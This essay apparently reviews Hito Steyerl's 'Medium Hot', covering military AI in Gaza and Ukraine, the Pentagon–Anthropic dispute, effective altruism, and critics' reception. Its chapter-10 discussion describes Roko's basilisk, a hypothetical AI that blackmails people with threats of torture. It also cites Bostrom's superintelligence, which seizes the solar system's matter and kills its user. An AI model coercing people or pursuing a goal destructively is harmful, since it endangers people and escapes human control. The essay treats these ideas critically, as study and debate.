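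The best evidence for Steyerl's argument comes from face recognition. Clearview AI built a face-search engine from billions of pictures it had copied from the web. It gave Ukraine free access in March 2022, and officials used it to identify dead Russian soldiers. Three anonymous Israeli intelligence officials confirmed to *The New York Times* that face recognition was used in Gaza, according to Ynetnews. In these cases, pictures that people had posted for other reasons, or technology developed from such pictures, were used in a war. ArtReview says the book also describes how military software companies test and refine their tools in war zones, and Ukraine fits that description well.

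Lavender, an Israeli system, is harder to judge. *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024) summarises an account of it that the magazines *+972* and *Local Call* published in April 2024. According to unnamed intelligence officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants from photographs, phone data, communication patterns and social connections. It then scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100. At one point its list of potential targets held 37,000 people. The officers said they often spent only seconds checking a name, mostly to confirm that it belonged to a man, although the army knew that the system was right only 90 percent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants.

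The army rejected this account. Its statement, which The Guardian printed in *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. The army denied using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist and said that analysts must verify each target independently. RUSI, a British defence institute, concludes in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the systems, but that the evidence suggests speed took priority over accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the army's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

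The army's use of commercial AI is better documented. Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) drew on internal company data and interviews for *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*. They found that by March 2024 the army was using Microsoft and OpenAI technology nearly 200 times as much as just before the Hamas attack of October 2023. An intelligence officer told them that he used the technology to search transcripts and translations of intercepted messages, which the army can check against its own targeting systems. Another officer had seen targeting mistakes caused by bad machine translation. The army told them that its AI tools "make more targets faster", without loss of accuracy. This statement doesn't quite contradict the earlier denial, since a target can be a building, but it confirms that AI helps to choose what the army attacks.

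Almost none of this concerns image-making. The commercial models used in Gaza mainly handled language, and Lavender's reported inputs were mostly records of phones and contacts. Steyerl's link between AI companies and war is well documented, but she connects AI pictures to war largely by analogy.

### Mechanical Kurds

Steyerl's 13-minute film *Mechanical Kurds* (2025) tries to close that gap. It combines AI-generated scenes with footage from Domiz, a refugee camp in Iraqi Kurdistan. According to Meer's *Mechanical Kurds*, three Kurdish-Syrian refugees in the film describe drawing "bounding boxes", the frames that teach software where an object is in a picture. Later, a Kurdish journalist recalls a drone attack that killed two fellow passengers. Steyerl told Somaini that the machine vision these workers had helped develop "was installed in drones among many other things", and that the drones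 were shooting at people in the same region.

Joe Lloyd of *Studio International* writes that the workers categorised footage from military cameras, and that their labels helped to train image-recognition models for driverless cars and drones. The workers didn't know what their labels were for. But Lloyd also reports that the streets they labelled reminded them of the United States, Switzerland, China and Germany, which sounds much more like material for cars. A method for recognising pedestrians could certainly be used in a drone, but none of these accounts names the client, the model and the drone, as they would have to do to show that this happened. The film does establish the disturbing fact that people in a region under drone attack did this kind of work for little money.

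### A war economy?

Steyerl writes that "in the absence of a killer app", the AI industry falls back on "the original killer apps – weapons" (quoted by Smith-Laing). AI companies have become keener on military customers. Mednick and colleagues report that OpenAI changed its terms in 2024 to allow some national security work, and that Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025. But weapons don't look like a fallback for products that won't sell, since Anthropic's Pentagon contract of July 2025 was worth up to $200 million when its sales were running at about $4 billion a year.

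Steyerl turns to "Situational Awareness" (2024), an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argues that the race to build superintelligence is part of a new arms race and that America must win it, with natural gas supplying much of the power. He expects the government to run the effort by 2027 or 2028, on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Steyerl asks what all this is for, and jokingly suggests automatic uploads to TikTok and websites full of identical holiday flats. But Aschenbrenner wants the computing power for military and scientific supremacy and has little interest in pictures. He wrote as a private forecaster, so the essay reflects what one influential insider wanted, not what any government had decided.

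Steyerl became more direct after finishing the book. She told Günseli Yalcinkaya of *Spike* in 2025 that "techno-fascism" had been less present when she was writing. She accused Palantir, an American data company, of building deportation databases, and the White House of posting "fascist slop". The US immigration agency had given Palantir a contract of about $30 million in April that year for a system to track deportations.

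The pictures matter more for Steyerl's thesis. In February 2025 Donald Trump posted an AI-generated video of Gaza as a luxury resort with a golden statue of himself. This connects an image generator directly to a war, as a source of propaganda. Yet Solo Avital, the filmmaker who made the video, said that it was satire and that Trump had posted it without permission. The video spread outside its maker's control and changed meaning as it did, which is close to what Steyerl described in 2009 and suggests that circulation still matters a great deal.

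### The Pentagon against Anthropic

In the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, a company and a state did not act as one bloc. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the dispute, drawing on the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, demanded that it accept "all lawful uses" within three days. Anthropic refused, and in March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk. Anthropic was the first American company to receive that designation, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

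Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, and in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The San Francisco court held that the government had violated the company's freedom of speech, according to Mealey's *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*. In October Anthropic asked the appeals court for a rehearing, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

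Microsoft also reduced the Israeli army's access to some cloud and AI products after reports of mass surveillance in Gaza, according to Value the Markets' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*. So companies do sometimes refuse governments, which Steyerl's spectrum doesn't account for. But the refusals are narrow. Anthropic was a willing military supplier, and its surveillance clause protected Americans, not the people in Gaza or Kurdistan whom Steyerl writes about. The government also punished a supplier for setting limits, which supports her expectation of a war economy better than Aschenbrenner's essay does.

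The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Pentagon feared relying on a tool that its supplier could change. Steyerl has the same worry about artists who rely on Adobe, but the Pentagon, unlike the artists, could order the product removed from its systems within 180 days.

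## What does the book say about AI and human extinction, and how did critics judge its politics?

In chapter 10 of *Medium Hot*, Steyerl extends her worry about depending on a supplier to whether people have any choice about AI at all. She begins with Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from 2010 named after a mythical reptile with a deadly glance. She presents it as a bet in which you can support or oppose the development of a superintelligent AI, but somebody will build it anyway, and it will then torture those who opposed it forever.

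A user called Roko posted the original, stranger argument on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the year before. Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* explains it using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $10, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting pays better whatever the other player does, so under standard decision theory both players should defect, and each ends up with $1. But someone playing against an exact copy of herself knows that both will make the same choice, so each will get either $10 or $1, and she should cooperate. Yudkowsky had proposed a "timeless" decision theory under which two players can cooperate in this way if each knows how the other decides.

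Roko noticed that the same connection might let a future AI threaten people living now. Suppose Alice lives now and knows exactly how Bob, a future AI, will make decisions. If Bob will punish everyone who failed to help create it, Alice has a reason to help before Bob exists. Roko feared that even a benevolent AI might do this, because it would want to exist as soon as possible. It might punish people who knew about the risk of human extinction but gave less than all their disposable income to reduce it.

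Other LessWrong users mostly rejected the argument. Once the AI exists, punishing people uses up resources and can't change the past. Nobody alive knows a future AI in the detail that Alice needs. The AI would also do better to let people believe the threat and never carry it out. Even if it could commit itself in advance, the threat would be worth making only if this number were positive:

value of the threat = p · B − (1 − p) · C

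Here p is the chance that the threat wins over someone who wouldn't otherwise have helped, B is what the AI gains from that help, and C is what it loses by punishing someone who still refuses. If people refuse regardless of the threat, p is zero and the AI can only lose. Yudkowsky advised people to ignore all such blackmail. He also called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years, which made it famous. He later explained he had thought Roko's version was obviously wrong but feared some variant might be dangerous.

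Bensinger (2015) points out in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* that Roko wanted nobody to build such an AI. When another user predicted that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the developers' gates, Roko sided with the mob. Steyerl leaves this out, though it would have suited her, since she also says no to the basilisk.

### Rule without a choice

Steyerl treats the basilisk less as a problem in decision theory than as a heraldic animal, like the one that symbolises Basel, and asks what kind of state it stands for. Her first suggestion is the "network state", an idea the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan described in 2022, in which an online community, often built on cryptocurrency, acquires territory and begins to govern it. The aim of one such project, Praxis, is to crowdfund a city in the Mediterranean. She told Yalcinkaya in *Spike* that the network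 state's predecessor was the special economic zone, which states set up to suit capital.

More broadly, Steyerl thinks the basilisk represents the automation of social contracts. It offers people a choice, then makes a threat that leaves only one answer. She sees the same pattern in decades of claims that there is no alternative to neoliberalism. People in the AI industry do often argue this way. Aschenbrenner, for example, says that superintelligence is coming anyway, so the only question is who builds it first.

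Steyerl next compares AI labs to Biosphere 2, a sealed greenhouse in Arizona where crews rehearsed living in a space colony between 1991 and 1994. Oxygen fell to dangerous levels, the pollinating insects died out and the crew split into two hostile factions, while cockroaches and ants did well. Steve Bannon, later an adviser to Donald Trump, managed the project in its last phase. Steyerl adds that Biosphere 2 apparently inspired *Big Brother*, a television show that shuts contestants in a house and removes them one by one. She sees such shows as celebrating "extinction as spectacle" and as a template for autocratic politics, from Silvio Berlusconi to Trump, whose line on *The Apprentice* was "You're fired". The failed experiment thus had a large, unplanned cultural effect, and she expects the same of AI labs.

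This is a good analogy for unintended effects, but it has problems as history. Steyerl calls *Big Brother* "arguably the first-ever reality TV show", but MTV's *The Real World* began in 1992, seven years earlier. Berlusconi came to power in 1994, five years before *Big Brother* began, so he can't have learned from it.

### Artificial stupidity

Steyerl thinks artificial stupidity has already escaped from the AI labs. She uses the term for the way "poor" and hallucinating AIs were restructuring society "more by dysfunction than by efficiency". Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person at most tasks, was "still unrealised" when she wrote. She thinks artificial stupidity spreads because barely functional products make more money than good ones. For example, a carmaker fakes its emissions figures and keeps selling cars, or a company hires people to imitate an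 AI.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which she doesn't mention, shows how much damage crude automation can do. Between 2015 and 2019 the government checked welfare payments by spreading people's yearly income evenly over the year, so anyone with irregular work could seem to owe money. It unlawfully demanded about A$1.8 billion from more than 400,000 people. The scheme closely matches her description but doesn't fit her explanation well, because the government had to cancel the debts or refund the money.

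The idea leaves out the harm AI can do when it works. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 security flaws in one month and credited language models for the number, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). Attackers can use the same capability. Elsewhere in the book, Steyerl takes AI's competence more seriously. In "Mean Images" she fears better face recognition, and in chapter 8 she treats progress in AI as a real aim of its developers. According to a passage Harrison quotes, they care about art because advanced AI needs common sense, and aesthetic judgement is one of the "instrumental milestones" on the way there.

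A machine can also be competent and stupid at the same time. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) imagined a superintelligence that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. It would be very good at solving the problem but wouldn't understand why anyone had set it. Steyerl could have called this an extreme case of artificial stupidity, but she treats the fear of extinction as a distraction.

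### Where the fear comes from

Steyerl argues against that fear mostly by telling its history. While people were preoccupied with the basilisk, she writes, neoreactionaries such as Curtis Yarvin and Nick Land joined the discussions on LessWrong, which may have become an "involuntary incubator" for the ideas of the alt-right. She traces longtermist fears about AI back to the basilisk. Longtermism is the view that improving the very distant future is a moral priority. In her account, longtermism produced effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time. She counts effective altruism among "large-scale scams" because of its association with the cryptocurrency fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried.

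Much of the chronology is wrong. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good discussed machines that would design their successors, though he wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early. But eight years before Roko's post, Bostrom put badly programmed superintelligence fourth on a rough ranking of what might suddenly wipe out intelligent life. He also thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster of any kind below 25 percent. Yudkowsky published a paper on AI as a global risk in 2008. Roko's post was about people who already gave money to prevent extinction, so Roko took the fear for granted.

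The rest of Steyerl's genealogy has similar problems. Effective altruism grew out of giving to the global poor, before anyone used the word "longtermism". Bankman-Fried gave a lot of money to its causes, which is a good reason to ask what the movement overlooked, but his fraud doesn't discredit charities that provide malaria nets. Yarvin began blogging in 2007, two years before LessWrong existed. Steyerl does say that Yudkowsky "believably" distanced himself from the alt-right, but she also calls him the founder of RationalWiki, an outside site that she relies on for her account of neoreaction. According to Alignment Forum, RationalWiki helped spread the belief that LessWrong's users accepted Roko's argument.

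Even a correct account of where the fear of AI came from wouldn't settle whether AI could cause human extinction, because people can get a true belief from a horror story. Steyerl quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that building a superhumanly smart AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth, and replies that the basilisk scared him. She gives no reason to think that people could control such a machine, or that nobody will build one.

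Dejan Grba, an artist and researcher who shares much of Steyerl's politics, does address the substance of the argument in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025). He objects that Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats superintelligence as obviously possible without explaining how it would arise. He also sees no reason why software that pursues a fixed goal would adopt domination as its purpose. The first objection has lost some force as models have improved. The second doesn't affect the solar-system calculator example, in which the system takes the matter because its task requires it, without having domination as a goal.

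### The charge of eugenics

Steyerl writes that effective altruism "heavily leans into eugenicism". She cites Bostrom, who she says decried a correlation between fertility and lack of intelligence and thought it should be corrected. Bostrom's 2002 paper says, in a short passage on "dysgenic" pressures, that intellectual achievement and fertility seem to be negatively correlated in some places, and that humanity might over a long time become "less brainy but more fertile". Bostrom then gives three reasons not to worry: IQ scores had been rising for a century, parents would soon be able to choose their children's genes, and evolution is too slow to matter before other developments overtake it. He proposes no correction, though he presents genetic selection as one thing that would make the problem go away.

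There is worse evidence against Bostrom that Steyerl doesn't use. Gault and Pearson (2023), in *Prominent AI Philosopher and 'Father' of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email*, report that in the mid-1990s he wrote to a mailing list that Black people were less intelligent than white people, said he thought this was true, and used a racial slur. Bostrom completely repudiated the message in *Apology for an Old Email* (January 2023). He wrote that he did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood" but favoured wide parental choice in genetic screening, including some enhancements. On whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups, he said he would leave the debate to people with more relevant knowledge.

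Oxford University investigated and told Bostrom in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. Some academics found his answer on eugenics evasive, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*, and the Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words "unequivocally". Steyerl's suspicion of Bostrom is therefore understandable, but one member is not enough evidence for her charge against a whole movement, particularly when its best-known organisation denounced him.

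### Does talk of extinction hide present harm?

Steyerl's moral objection is stronger than her history. She writes that sick and poor people already die because governments cut health care, and that borders and state violence kill others. She calls this "accelerated extinction". Bostrom's paper shows why someone who cares about such deaths might distrust longtermists. He writes that, from the perspective of humankind as a whole, world wars and the worst epidemics are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He classes a Nazi-style Reich that lasted only a decade as an "endurable" risk, although he adds that endurable does not mean acceptable. Grba points out that Bostrom's definition of existential risk also covers a fair, sustainable future without major technological progress, which few people outside transhumanism would class with nuclear holocaust.

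Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms. *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* reports their three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which concerned them more. Steyerl has more than public attention in mind, though, and experiments with headlines can't show whether extinction talk affects research funding or how ministers spend their time.

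She also says that the fear serves a right-wing technology elite. Some of the industry's leaders do combine warnings with hype. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI and went on building it. But the right-wing investors she has in mind have mostly turned against such warnings. Peter Thiel, whom she names, was an early donor to Yudkowsky's institute, yet in lectures in 2025 he gave Yudkowsky as an example of what a modern Antichrist might be like. No AI company could want what Yudkowsky proposes, which is to stop the training of the most powerful models worldwide, if necessary by air strikes on data centres that defy a ban, as Steyerl mentions.

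People on both the left and the right now share this worry. Bannon, the manager in her Biosphere story, signed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, as did people well to his left. In December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, called AI a national emergency and again urged a pause and a ban, as *Newsweek* reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*.

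A pause would also slow the building of the data centres that Steyerl objects to in chapter 6, so it could serve both causes. She and Bostrom would disagree about nearly everything else, but they fear much the same people. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks includes a repressive world government run by the small group that controls the first superintelligence, and Steyerl's list of dangers at the end of chapter 10 includes "military-purpose AGI" and "crypto-sovereigns".

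### Saying no

Throughout the chapter, Steyerl pretends that somebody has replaced her pictures of the basilisk with photographs of people in work overalls. They spell *hayır*, Turkish for "no", with their bodies in protest against the 2017 referendum that gave President Erdoğan much greater powers. If the basilisk can send threats from the future, she suggests, perhaps a commune of "red hackers" can send these photographs back as advice. Then she admits that she changed the slides herself. She ends with "Now decide", after writing that nobody from the future will help and that people who want a different future must "actively change something in the present".

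Refusal is the right answer to the original basilisk, because the AI has no reason to carry out a threat if nobody acts on it. A government is different because it already exists, can punish people easily, and frightens others with each punishment. Steyerl doesn't mention that the Turkish No campaign lost the referendum by about 49 percent to 51. Refusing was still worth trying, but it needed more votes, and Steyerl doesn't discuss in the chapter how to get them.

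### What the critics wanted

Critics mostly admired *Medium Hot*. Smith-Laing, in *Apollo*, calls it "a brilliant salvo against exploitative blandness" and finds the essays convincing despite their wild reasoning, though he warns that people who follow AI will already know some of the material. Critics disagree about how hard the book is to read. Kirkus Reviews says the technical jargon will challenge many readers but reward those who endure it, while Harrison, in *The Baffler*, finds the style surprisingly accessible. In *Hito Steyerl. Medios calientes. Las imágenes en la era del calor (2017–2024)*, Lozano Jiménez (2025) ranks the Spanish edition among the most consistent and productive contributions to the debate.

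Penguin Random House quotes further praise in its publicity, which naturally leaves out complaints. Cassie Packard of *Frieze* says the book offers theoretical tools for understanding how images are changing, and Larissa Pham of *Art in America* thinks Steyerl takes her position "more decisively and simply than ever before".

The main complaint elsewhere is that Steyerl describes problems without proposing solutions. In ArtReview, Terry Nguyen calls her analyses persuasive and deeply researched but is disappointed that they don't add up to a manifesto for artists, actors and other people whose work becomes training data. Nguyen finds her "altogether resigned", citing a joke from 2023 that anyone who wanted to automate her should go ahead, and faults her for mentioning SenseTime's surveillance of Uighurs without examining the atrocities. ArtReview's *Duty Free Art* (2017), a review of her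 previous collection, had made a similar complaint, calling her talks and essays "breathlessly inconclusive".

Harrison was desperate to share the book with everyone he knew, but maddened by how many issues it raises without following through. He wanted "a polemic with an overt call to action", perhaps an open document that others could keep changing, because he thinks exposing a problem is not always enough. His example is ImageNet Roulette, a website that the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen built in 2019. It labelled people's selfies with categories from ImageNet, a widely used set of training pictures, and some of the labels were insults, such as "slut" and "Jihadist". ImageNet's researchers responded by removing more than half of the 1.2 million pictures in its "people" category, but Harrison argues that by then the prejudices must already have passed into countless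 other systems.

Steyerl tells her readers to decide, so it is fair to ask what they should decide to do, even if a collection of essays doesn't have to be a manifesto. More oddly, none of these reviewers objects to the history in chapter 10. Smith-Laing quotes the chapter's closing list of dangers and adds that, if Steyerl is right, her readers will at least know what is happening to them. The paperback, which Verso published in June 2026, has the same 192 pages as the hardback, so it probably contains no long reply to her critics.

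### Strikes and a data commons

Steyerl offers more than a refusal, though much of it is outside the book. Nguyen reports that she compares the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike to "reverse entropy". The phrase fits her picture of digital workers as scattered particles of noise, since a strike brings them together. The strike is also a good example because, after 148 days, the writers won a contract under which studios can't credit AI as a writer or make writers use it, and must tell them when material they receive came from AI. The contract left open whether studios may train AI on the writers' scripts, so it did more to protect their jobs than to address what Steyerl calls data theft.

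When Yalcinkaya asked what other infrastructures exist, Steyerl listed data commons (collections that a community owns and governs), public AI models, open-source technology and the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media sites that can exchange posts. She admitted that they are inconvenient, reach few people and lack "addictive sloptainment". She and Francis Hunger have also started a website, carrier-bag.net, to collect tutorials on protecting one's data. But she put a different attitude to political organisation first, because without cooperation between people "tech in itself cannot solve the problem".

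That list of starting points is a better reply to the charge of resignation than to the charge that she has no programme. She doesn't say who would pay for a public model or decide what goes into it. Those questions matter because LAION-5B was free and looked much like a commons, yet it included Steyerl's face without her consent. According to Harrison, it also contained more than 1,000 images classified as child sexual abuse material, and its makers withdrew it for a time in December 2023. A better commons would need rules about consent and people with the time and authority to enforce them.
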